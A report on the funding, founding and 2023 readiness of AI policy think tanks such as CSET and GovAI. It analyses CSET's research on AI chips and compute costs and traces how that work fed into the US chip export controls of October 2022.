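# AI policy think tanks founded with philanthropic money, 2016–2022, and how ready they were in 2023

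## Who were these think tanks, and who paid for them?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by the spring of 2023 artificial intelligence was urgent for governments that had previously given it little time. An official in Washington, London or Brussels might have a few weeks to brief a minister on what the new systems could do, draft a position on regulating them, or find somebody to hire who understood them. Most departments had few AI specialists. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, attributes this to modern government's permanent habit of dealing with the urgent before the important, and offers ministries what it calls "extra hands". Many of the outside experts available to officials in 2023 worked for organisations less than seven years old.

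Foundations and wealthy individuals paid for these organisations between 2016 and 2022. The most prominent were the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside Oxford University. Several institutes focused on the ethics and social effects of AI started in the same years, funded by a largely different set of foundations. Most of these organisations are think tanks in the loose sense that they study policy questions and try to get the results to policymakers.

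In this report, a think tank is ready if it already has relevant published work, trained people and access to officials when demand for its help suddenly rises. Published work counts if it bears on a question officials are now asking and came out before they asked it. Trained people matter because they can answer follow-up questions in meetings, and because governments that write new rules need staff to run them. Access includes briefings, testimony and citations, as well as whether an official will take the group's call. A group can pass one of these tests and fail another, for example by publishing an excellent paper that nobody in government has heard of.

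*Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Luke Muehlhauser's account of the AI policy grants he helped to run at the foundation Open Philanthropy, describes an older example of foundation-funded policy work. In 1991, the Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded a task force on proliferation, and Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it on who would control the arsenal. Shortly before publication, Carnegie's president arranged for Carter and his co-authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the two senators introduced a law, which Carter helped to draft, that funded the dismantling of weapons in former Soviet states. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

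Muehlhauser uses the story only to show that governing a technology can have very large effects, and he does not suggest that AI poses the same kind of danger. In a footnote, he quotes Carter's later account that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when the briefing took place. Nunn said the report had an "astounding effect", but some version of the law might well have passed without it. Most claims that a think tank caused a policy are open to the same doubt.

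### The groups and their donors

The largest donor in this field was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can per dollar or per hour. Part of that movement gives priority to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, and counts advanced AI among the main sources of it. Open Philanthropy described its concern as "transformative AI", which Muehlhauser defines as software that affects the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a later statement by Coefficient Giving, says one reason for philanthropists to step in is that firms have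 comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety.

| Organisation | Founded | Founders | Main early money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, Washington | Early 2019 | Jason Matheny | Open Philanthropy | Advice to policymakers on security and new technology, at first mainly AI |
| GovAI, Oxford | 2018; independent since 2021 | Allan Dafoe | Open Philanthropy | Research and training on how governments and companies should handle AI |
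| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, London | By 2021, as Alpenglow | Angus Mercer, Sophie Dannreuther | Jaan Tallinn | Helping the UK government prepare for extreme risks, including AI and pandemics |
| Center for AI Safety, San Francisco | 2022 | Dan Hendrycks, Oliver Zhang | Open Philanthropy | Safety research, training of researchers, advocacy |
| Alignment Research Center, Berkeley | 2021 | Paul Christiano | Open Philanthropy | Technical research on aligning AI with human interests |
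| AI Now Institute, New York | 2017 | Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker | Luminate and other foundations; some corporate money | Study of AI's social consequences and of the industry's power |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, London | 2018 | Nuffield Foundation | Nuffield Foundation | Evidence and public deliberation on the ethics of data and AI |
| DAIR | December 2021 | Timnit Gebru | Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations, Kapor Center | AI research rooted in communities and free of large technology firms |
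| RAND, Santa Monica | 1948 | Grew out of a US Air Force project | US government contracts | General policy research; CSET's founding director has run it since 2022 |

GovAI dates from 2018 but traces its origins to a research group at Yale in 2016 and a programme at Oxford in 2017. Its research agenda lists among its main subjects compute, the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. GovAI studies how decisions about access to compute could shape what happens. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience appears in early grant lists under the name Alpenglow. Its founders came from the civil service, so it had some access to government before it had published much. According to biographies on the website of CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, Mercer had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development,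 and Dannreuther had worked across seven government departments.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the second major donor to the groups concerned with catastrophe, and he gives partly through a process organised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a recommendation of $1,013,000 of his money for Alpenglow in the first half of 2021, and its *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists another $885,000 for the second half. *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, an entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, puts the total from this source at more than $2.8 million by June 2022. The entry also mentions more than £1 million from a private foundation whose main interests were impact investing and low- and middle-income countries, so not all the money came from people worried about AI.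 Open Philanthropy later gave a larger grant of £4 million over three years and offered to match up to £3 million raised elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy's other grants in this group varied widely in size and in how long the funding lasted. It gave the Center for AI Safety $5.16 million in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. Within a year it made what it called an "exit grant" of $1,866,559 to the center, enough for about one year of operations. The Alignment Research Center received $1.25 million over two years, also in November 2022. One general-support grant gave GovAI $600,000 over three years. Open Philanthropy also funded smaller policy groups, granting $1,461,194 over two years to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and $828,049, partly for salaries, to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

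The ethics institutes drew on foundations with a longer record in civil rights, social policy and public-interest technology. New York University's engineering school celebrated the launch of AI Now, a centre for studying AI's social implications, in November 2017. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory, lists a $1.5 million grant that year from Luminate, a philanthropic organisation set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar (the entry appears twice, apparently a duplicate). AI Now also had some corporate money in its early years. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks advocacy groups' funding, names Microsoft Research and the AI company DeepMind among its past supporters. AI Now has operated independently since mid-2022 and now takes no money from corporate donors.

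In London, the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research, committed £5 million over five years to start the Ada Lovelace Institute. It had first gathered partners including the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, the trade association for technology companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute later also received money from Luminate, the Health Foundation and a public body, the Arts and Humanities Research Council.

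Timnit Gebru started DAIR, the Distributed AI Research Institute, exactly a year after she lost her job as co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team. SiliconANGLE (2021), a technology news site, reported that DAIR started with $3.7 million and named five donors, including the Rockefeller Foundation. DAIR's own announcement named the other four but not Rockefeller. Gebru wanted researchers around the world to set their own agenda from the experience of their communities, and she objected to talk of AI as superhuman and beyond control. In 2023 that objection put DAIR at odds with groups that warned of extinction. Advising ministries was never DAIR's main aim, which matters when judging its readiness.

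Their funding varied widely. CSET's first grant was worth $11 million a year, while Nuffield committed £1 million a year to the Ada Lovelace Institute. All of DAIR's starting money would have covered about four months of CSET's first budget. Any comparison of what these groups had ready in 2023 has to account for these differences.

They were more alike in the form of their funding, much of which was general support that a group can spend as it sees fit. CSET's second director, Dewey Murdick, said this let researchers choose the most important topics without being tied to short-term project deliverables, and AI Now says its funding is generally not earmarked for particular projects. For readiness, this may matter as much as the amount of funding. A think tank that depends on commissions tends to study what its clients already want to know, and in 2019 few clients wanted to know about advanced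 AI. AI Now, a group with quite different politics, describes its method as spotting and using "policy windows", which is close to a definition of readiness.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid for CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET. Its published reasons, in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, amount to a bet on the situation of 2023.

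Open Philanthropy expected that if AI research kept up its pace, demands for government action would become more frequent. Governments might then fund or regulate AI in ways that greatly changed its benefits and risks, but whether those changes were good or bad would depend on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy therefore funded CSET to provide good advice on an ongoing basis, without asking it to promote any particular law, because it thought well-informed policymakers would do better whatever the details turned out to be.

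Muehlhauser, who also investigated the CSET grant, later explained this preference in more detail. For many policy goals, Open Philanthropy did not know whether success would be good or bad. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might favour development in countries with lower safety standards. He calls this doubt about whether an effect is positive or negative "sign uncertainty". It can lower a goal's expected value so much that the goal isn't worth funding. Research, training and advice are less affected, though somebody still has to decide what to advise.

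Open Philanthropy thought that people in national security and foreign policy often cared too much about technological superiority, and that superiority is not the same thing as security. The point came from *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Being ahead does not prevent accidents or what Danzig calls emergent effects, which belong to a whole system and cannot be found in any of its parts. His example is the First World War, as a consequence of the way armies had adapted to new technology. Open Philanthropy feared that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make some dangers much worse, such as arms races and crises in which each side feels it must strike first or lose the chance. It hoped that CSET would raise this concern with the officials who made decisions.

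CSET aimed to assess technological developments around the world, especially in countries of interest to US policymakers, to offer practical options through reports and briefings, and to prepare staff, students and affiliates for important posts in the policy community. These goals correspond closely to the tests of readiness, which are published work, access and trained people, so the tests measure CSET against roughly the standard it set for itself.

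The goals were in tension with the worry about superiority, because an American centre that measures rival countries' technological progress for defence and intelligence readers supplies what a government would want if it meant to stay ahead. Insofar as Open Philanthropy addressed this in the grant document, it did so by pointing to the people chosen. Jason Matheny, the first director, had led IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and was a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. Open Philanthropy checked his reputation in confidential conversations with people in defence, intelligence and policymaking. It also thought him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology, and believed that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at low cost. His founding team included William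 Hannas, a former CIA analyst of Chinese science, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst. Critics who later argued that donors had shaped the field's advice saw such ties as part of the problem.

Open Philanthropy also listed its doubts about the grant. It might be premature, because the benefits and risks of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood, and useful advice might not be available yet. If CSET succeeded in drawing attention to AI as a security matter, regulation could arrive too early. Open Philanthropy said that heavy government involvement might be harmful at that time, which does not fit well with its later reputation as a steady promoter of regulation. The project depended on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Like any new organisation, CSET would face unforeseen difficulties. Open Philanthropy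 went ahead because it practises "hits-based" giving, accepting that many grants will achieve little in the hope that a few achieve a great deal.

### How much CSET received

Published funding totals for CSET differ, mostly because of what they include. Open Philanthropy's grants are the firmest evidence. After the original $55 million, it recommended $8 million in January 2021. In August 2021 it recommended a further $38.92 million over three years, according to Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give. The three grants total $101.92 million.

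CSET described the same expansion differently, announcing that Open Philanthropy was adding $42 million to its original $55 million grant (a total of $97 million) and that CSET's total funds for 2019 to 2025 would exceed $100 million. The larger figure may include money from other donors, whom CSET thanked in the same announcement. They included Georgetown itself, the Hewlett Foundation and a network of universities that promotes public-interest technology. In November 2019, Hewlett gave $2 million over two years for a programme on AI and cybersecurity.

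The $42 million is about $3 million more than the August 2021 grant alone and about $5 million less than the two 2021 grants together. Perhaps the university agreements divided the money differently from the grant listings. The discrepancy is under five per cent of the whole, so it is safe to say that CSET had about $100 million for its first six or seven years and that nearly all of it came from Open Philanthropy. Adding the $97 million to the "more than $100 million" would count the same money twice.

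By the time of that announcement CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. Matheny had left in 2021 for the White House, where he led policy on technology and national security, and Murdick had replaced him as director. Matheny's departure was supposed to make Open Philanthropy reconsider its funding, but the funding went up. Either the centre depended on its founder less than the donor had feared, or the donor was content to have him in the White House, since CSET's third goal described that kind of move.

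### Why RAND belongs in the story

Matheny next moved to RAND, a much older institution that has advised the US government since the early Cold War. He became its president and chief executive in July 2022 (RAND 2022), and his short list of priorities on arrival included preventing technological disaster. When ChatGPT appeared five months later, Matheny, on whom Open Philanthropy had placed its largest bet in AI policy, was running a research body with its own contracts and long-standing relations with federal agencies. A March 2023 biography on file with the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee lists positions at IARPA, CSET, the White House and RAND.

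After Matheny moved to RAND, Open Philanthropy made one gift of $6 million to RAND for him to spend at his discretion, and he assigned it to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. The gift came after a round of support in July 2024, so it is not evidence of RAND's readiness in early 2023. RAND's standing with officials came from decades of government contracts, not philanthropy. The newer donors funded work on advanced AI in particular, and that work has continued. Matheny was still president in April 2026, and by then RAND's division for global and emerging risks had a centre on AI, security and technology and another on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work.

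## What had CSET published on chips and computing power before 2023?

CSET was writing about AI chips by December 2019, within a year of its launch. By January 2022 its researchers had published at least nine reports and briefs on chips, compute or controls on them. Most of these support the argument that a government that wants to influence AI abroad should focus on hardware, because a few friendly countries make the key hardware. In the last of the nine, they questioned how long increases in compute could keep driving progress.

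CSET's simplest account of why hardware matters is Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, written for policymakers in August 2020. Buchanan summed up modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computer scientists had long divided the subject into data, algorithms and computing power, and he thought officials should do the same. His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. The engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes. They devised an algorithm with about 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next word, and ran it on powerful computers for days. Some of the output seemed convincingly human to 88 per cent of readers.

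Buchanan wanted policymakers to understand the three components well enough to know what AI could and could not yet do. Officials can also use the triad to sort policies by the component they mainly affect. A privacy law affects data, a visa programme affects the people who write algorithms, and an export licence affects computing power.

In CSET's *AI Chips* (April 2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann wrote that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms "are not effective targets for controls". A government that wants controls would therefore focus on hardware. Data and algorithms are hard to restrict because anyone who obtains the files can copy them at almost no cost. Chips are easier to control because their owners can't copy them, factories have to make them, and customs officers can stop shipments.

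That conclusion is useful only if two other claims are true. Older or ordinary chips must be a poor substitute for the best ones, or a country under an embargo will use the lesser chips instead. The best chips must also come from few enough places for a handful of governments to agree on a policy.

### What an old chip costs

Khan and Mann built a cost model to support the claim about substitutes. The technology site TechSpot reproduced part of it in *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*. TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, is the world's leading contract chipmaker. A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory prints many chips at once, and the industry labels each generation of manufacturing with a length in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means smaller transistors, the switches that do the calculating, so more fit on each wafer.

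| Generation | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass production began | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Capital used up per wafer, 2020 | $993 | $1,494 | $2,330 | $4,235 |
| Other costs and mark-up per wafer | $2,990 | $4,498 | $7,016 | $12,753 |
| Factory's price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Factory's price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

The model starts with the cost of the factory's equipment, spread over the wafers it processes. Old factories have paid off most of their equipment, so the capital used up per wafer is low for the 2015 generation. The other costs and mark-up come to almost exactly three times the capital in every column, so Khan and Mann seem to have applied a fixed multiple instead of estimating each generation separately. Dividing the wafer price by the chip price gives about 12 chips per wafer for the oldest generation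 and about 71 for the newest. The newest wafer costs four times as much as the oldest but holds six times as much circuitry. A chip's total cost also includes work beyond what the factory charges for. Futu News' *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan*, an article on an investors' site, gives the model's total for a 5 nm chip as $426, including $80 for testing and related work. The $108 left after subtracting that and the factory's price is presumably the chip's share of the design costs.

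On these numbers, a buyer limited to the 2015 generation pays the factory only about 40 per cent more for the same circuitry, too little for an embargo to achieve much. The larger extra cost comes from running the chips, because large old transistors are slow and use a great deal of electricity. In *Why AI Chips Matter*, a short brief that accompanied the longer report, Khan (2020) estimated that the total cost was at least ten times higher for older chips over a usual working life of three years. He counted every generation in the table as state of the art, so the factor of ten applies to chips older than any of them.

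Khan also estimated that chips designed for AI are 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective for training as ordinary processors, because they do many simple calculations at once and at low precision. He multiplied the two gaps to get a combined advantage of 100 to 10,000 times. CSET estimated that a thousandfold gain in efficiency equals 26 years of the improvement that ordinary processors used to get from shrinking transistors.

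The multiplication is a problem for anyone who wants to control manufacturing, because most of the combined advantage may come from design, and a country with good chip designers and old factories could keep that part. It would lose the factor of ten from newer factories. Khan and Mann wrote that training a leading system could take a month and cost $100 million, and that staying at the frontier without the best chips was "virtually impossible". Ten times that cost is $1 billion, which would have been out of reach for most companies in 2020 but not for a large state. The model supports the view that controls make advanced AI slow and expensive for a rival, but not that they prevent it.

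Other groups also used CSET's figures. AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (September 2023) drew on Khan and Mann to explain why start-ups depended on a few large firms, citing their estimate that the best AI chips are 33 times as cost-effective as those from less advanced factories. AI Now was concerned with corporate power and did not want to help Washington compete with Beijing, but CSET had the best available figures on hardware costs.

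### Who makes the machines

The three main steps in making an AI chip are design, fabrication and packaging, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In 2020, American firms led in design and sold the software that designers everywhere used, including in China. Firms from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea owned nearly all the factories that could make the best chips, and Khan calculated that these factories made up only 8.5 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity. The factories bought their machines from American, Dutch and Japanese companies.

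The tightest bottleneck in chipmaking is the equipment that prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes it. Each machine reportedly cost $120 million in 2020, and a single wafer could need up to fourteen layers of this printing. Even a country that can pay for a new factory within a few years cannot quickly reproduce the decades of engineering in these machines.

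In *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (January 2021), Khan examined each stage of the industry to find where the United States and its allies had the most leverage. Its companion, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, lists the chokepoints: manufacturing equipment, advanced materials, design software and licences to existing chip designs. China needed all of them to make advanced chips and could get them only from the United States and its allies. Beijing was subsidising its chip industry heavily, but much of the money went on these foreign inputs. Khan therefore recommended that the United States and its allies put export controls on them, which would require firms to get a government licence before selling them abroad. The aim was to stop China from building an industry that the market would not have supported, and to keep advanced chipmaking in the United States and allied democracies.

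CSET's early work took a different approach to finished chips. In an April 2020 paper for CSET and the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, Khan and Carrick Flynn argued that democracies gain if China keeps relying on them for state-of-the-art chips. A section of Khan's 2021 brief covers the same security benefits. Selling China the chips complements withholding the machines. Without the machines, China cannot make the best chips and has to buy them. As long as it can buy them, its own chipmakers struggle to find customers, the revenue goes to allied firms, and the suppliers can still cut off a particular buyer later.

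The drawback is that China gets the chips. Whether a government should accept that depends on how much it fears what a rival might do with AI in the next few years, compared with a self-sufficient Chinese industry in ten or fifteen. By October 2022, some of these authors had moved into the US government, and the export rule it issued that month restricted advanced chips as well as tools. The question is open again. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), estimates that a US rule of January 2026 could allow the sale of up to a million chips to China, with officials deciding case by case. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) objects that exports to China add to the computing power that its ruling party can use against American interests.

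CSET's researchers also studied what might weaken American leverage over China. Remco Zwetsloot and Will Hunt pointed out that American chip companies depend on foreign graduates, so tight immigration limits would undermine the effort to bring advanced manufacturing home. CSET also warned that moving the production of chipmaking machines out of the United States would give up an important source of that leverage.

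The analysis is weakest on how long the leverage would last. Khan wrote that a concerted effort could keep China from producing state-of-the-art AI chips, which he defined as 16 nm or smaller, for at least a decade. Yet in their longer report, published the same month, he and Mann noted that a Chinese firm had recently gained a small amount of comparable capacity. The forecast makes sense only if it refers to large-scale production, and Khan did not specify the scale.

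These reports are also in some tension with Open Philanthropy's worry about the pursuit of technological superiority. In his brief, Khan calls the allied lead in chips a "competitive advantage that must be seized upon". He and Mann promised later work on how the control points might be used to make AI increase global stability, but the advice officials could act on in 2021 was about staying ahead.

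### The forecast that compute would run out

The case for controlling chips assumes that compute will continue to matter. In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET doubted that its growth could last. Researchers at OpenAI had found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, after decades of doubling about every two years. Lohn and Musser calculated what it would cost to maintain the faster pace.

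Lohn and Musser measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work a computer does in a day at a thousand trillion calculations per second. An ordinary laptop would need about a year to do it. A petaFLOPS-day cost about $450 at Google's cloud prices for its own AI chips, assuming the chips ran constantly at their advertised top speed. At that rate, the 3,640 petaFLOPS-days used to train GPT-3 cost about $1.65 million. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was probably closer, but they used low prices throughout to avoid exaggerating the problem.

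On the trend line, a model at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days of computing and cost more than $450 million. The projected cost doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than elevenfold a year. It reached $3.5 billion, the price of a large American fusion laboratory, in October 2022, and $13.25 billion, the estimated cost of finding the Higgs boson, in May 2023. In October 2024 it passed the cost of a year of the Apollo programme, about $450 billion in today's terms. By June 2026 a single training run would have cost more than the gross domestic product of the United States.

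Lohn and Musser found that cheaper chips would hardly delay the point at which the cost of staying on the trend line reaches GDP. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every four years, that cost still doubles about every 3.7 months and reaches GDP in November 2026. If a dollar buys twice as much every two years, the cost reaches GDP in May 2027.

Besides money, Lohn and Musser saw two other limits. The first was the supply of chips. They estimated that about 35 million AI accelerators a year went into data centres, and calculated that by December 2025 one model on the trend line would need all of them, running for three years. They also doubted that engineers could coordinate so many chips. Megatron-Turing, a language model announced in October 2021, had 530 billion parameters and ran on 4,480 chips, with each copy of the model spread over 280 of them. At larger scales, the traffic between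 chips could overwhelm the calculation. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years and suspected that it already had, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the computing power that the trend predicted for its release date.

CSET was right about the trend. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when a training run on the trend line would have cost roughly $9 billion. AI Now Institute estimated that GPT-4's final run cost around $50 million and that the whole training effort probably cost more than $100 million. CNAS's *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) reports that training compute for leading systems grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years, which works out to a doubling every five and a half months.

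Lohn and Musser also made an estimate for GPT-4, which they assumed would be a hundred times the size of GPT-3. They expected it to cost about $200 million and occupy 7,600 chips for a year. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips. That is the same amount of chip time if the run lasted just under four months. This was a very good forecast to make more than a year ahead and from outside OpenAI.

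Lohn and Musser's inference from the broken trend was less accurate. They wrote that future progress would probably rest far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute. Developers did improve their algorithms, but they also kept buying huge numbers of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI machines had doubled every nine months, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, has 200,000 chips and cost $7 billion, twice as much as the fusion laboratory. This comparison favors the forecast's critics, because xAI can use Colossus for many models over several years, whereas Lohn and Musser were estimating the cost of single training runs.

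Engineers have largely solved the coordination problem, one of the three limits, judging by a machine with more than forty times as many chips as Megatron-Turing used. The price of compute has also fallen faster than in the forecast's most favourable case. *Chip performance per dollar*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, shows an improvement of about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, or a doubling every 21 months.

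Chip supply is now the main limit on growth in computing power. Lohn and Musser put it at 35 million chips a year, which was far too high. Epoch AI counts roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the five largest designers in all the years up to late 2025, though the two counts differ somewhat in scope because Lohn and Musser included every accelerator going into data centres. The overestimate made their argument look weaker than it was, but their projection rises so steeply that even a tenfold error moves the date by only a year. In May 2026, CNAS described American AI companies as unable to get enough chips. The shortage has held growth below what companies would pay for, but Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated in November 2026, still shows computing capacity growing 2.6-fold in a year.

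The error mattered for policy because the recommendations followed from the forecast. Lohn and Musser advised the government to put talent ahead of outspending rivals on compute, through education and more visas for AI researchers. They wanted the National AI Research Resource, a planned federal programme to support academics, to teach skills as well as provide computing time. They also wanted the owners of large models to let vetted outsiders study those models, so that a few rich institutions would not control the field. Most of this is sensible whatever happens to compute. But an official who concluded from the brief that hardware would soon matter less would have been surprised in 2023, when Microsoft listed the availability of AI chips as a business risk and OpenAI's chief executive told Congress that his company was short of them.

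### What researchers said was holding them back

Musser, Lohn and three colleagues also surveyed AI researchers on the question. According to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the project's public archive, they ran the survey in June and July 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the report came out in 2023. CSET reports more than four hundred respondents. *Resource Democratization*, a later conference paper from the same project by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, reports more than five hundred participants, perhaps because it includes people who answered only some of the questions.

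Respondents named talent more often than compute when asked what was important to a project's success, what they would prioritize if they had more money, and what limited the projects they could take on. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. Academics spent less on compute than industry researchers but reported using similar amounts of hardware. Most academics did not consider computing resources a major reason to leave for a company. When asked what the government could usefully provide, most respondents chose grants, though many also chose compute.

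Compute mattered more once a project was under way. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising the results in *The AI innovation race*, reports that over three quarters of researchers cited insufficient computing power as a reason for revising projects. It also reports that 59 per cent thought compute had been the main driver of AI progress over the previous decade, but only 40 per cent expected it to be the main driver over the next one, while the share naming algorithms rose. CSET cautioned that some self-interest may have influenced these predictions, since researchers have reason to think that the future depends on research.

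The survey covered AI researchers in general, few of whom train the largest models. AI Now Institute notes that large-scale models use about a hundred times as much compute as other models of their time, and that the largest model from a university had used 1 per cent of the compute of the largest from industry. The survey respondents who used the most compute were also the most worried about getting enough of it. CSET concluded that giving researchers more compute, or denying it to a rival, may speed up or hold back some kinds of AI research and have little effect on others. Export controls on chips would therefore slow a rival's largest models most, and would have much less effect on the many military and commercial uses of AI that run on modest hardware.

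## How did that work feed into the US chip export controls of October 2022?

In 2021 Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan, Saif Khan and Tarun Chhabra, who had all worked at CSET, joined President Biden's White House staff. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department issued a rule that in practice ended sales to China of the best AI chips and of many tools for making them. The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, published the fullest account of the months in between. Its reporters interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymously.

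### From the transition to the rule

During Biden's transition, the group already had instructions to work on export controls for chipmaking equipment. Their colleagues included Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, backed them. The White House's talks with the Dutch and Japanese governments about equipment began at the inauguration, according to *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf 2022). This part of the policy closely followed CSET's advice. Khan had recommended in January 2021 that the United States and its allies withhold the machines.

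The plan later grew to cover AI chips themselves, a departure from what Khan and Carrick Flynn had wanted in 2020. They had wanted China to keep buying advanced chips from democracies, partly because the purchases deprived Chinese chipmakers of customers. Critics made much the same point in September 2022, when news of the first restrictions on chips came out. They argued that Chinese designers had failed to compete with the American firm Nvidia because they had too few customers, and that a ban on Nvidia's chips would give them those customers.

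Gregory Allen replied to the critics in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which he wrote just after the October rule. He thought their reasoning would be sound if the rule had banned only chips, but it also restricted the American software Chinese firms use to design AI chips, the machines Chinese factories use to make them, and the parts Chinese toolmakers would need to build such machines. Foreign factories could no longer make high-end AI chips for Chinese designers either. So as long as Chinese factories stay well behind, a Chinese designer might win Nvidia's customers but find nobody able to make its chips.

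The ban on foreign factories relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The first Trump administration had used the rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before selling American technology to listed organisations. Suppliers argued that goods made abroad were not American exports because they had not been shipped from the United States. In 2020 the department applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei. TSMC then needed a licence to sell to Huawei, and Huawei's chip-design subsidiary was out of the market for several years.

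Biden's staff applied the foreign direct product rule to a whole country. Every chip factory uses some American equipment, so the rule put every advanced AI chip in the world under US jurisdiction, as Rasser and Wolf point out. Two people told The Wire China that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the government shouldn't do to Russia what it was preparing to do to China. The United States used the rule against Russia straight after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, before it imposed the controls on China.

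Biden had approved the China controls by early 2022, after telling his staff to keep them narrow ("use a scalpel"). Talks with the Dutch and Japanese dragged on for months. Meanwhile, Nvidia was preparing for full production of a much better chip, the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises around the island. A former official said the exercises did not prompt the controls but had "clarified" the need to move fast. That month the government privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China. On 16 September Sullivan said publicly that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

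The rule came out three weeks later without the allies. Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, called it a "down payment" in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). The allies had wanted to see that the United States had something at stake too. He said the eleven or so American tools on the new list had no foreign competitors. Rasser and Wolf thought the Dutch firm ASM International and Japan's Tokyo Electron could produce substitutes within months, so the policy needed both governments to join fairly soon.

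In January 2023 Sullivan met separately with his Dutch and Japanese counterparts at Blair House, and both countries agreed by the end of the month to follow the American lead. Their controls remained looser. For example, American firms could not service advanced machines in China, while Dutch and Japanese firms could still do routine work on theirs. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan wanted to keep military AI from China but was also plainly following Washington, since it could bear lost sales more easily than a conflict with the United States.

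### Which chips needed a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip reached two limits at once. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for its connections to other chips. Officials would presume against granting most licences.

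The multiplication is there because a chip can usually do twice as many calculations if the numbers are half as long. The data sheet that Nvidia (2021) published for the A100 shows this neatly:

| Length of numbers | Trillion operations per second | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 312 | 4,992 |
| 8 bits | 624 | 4,992 |
| 4 bits | 1,248 | 4,992 |

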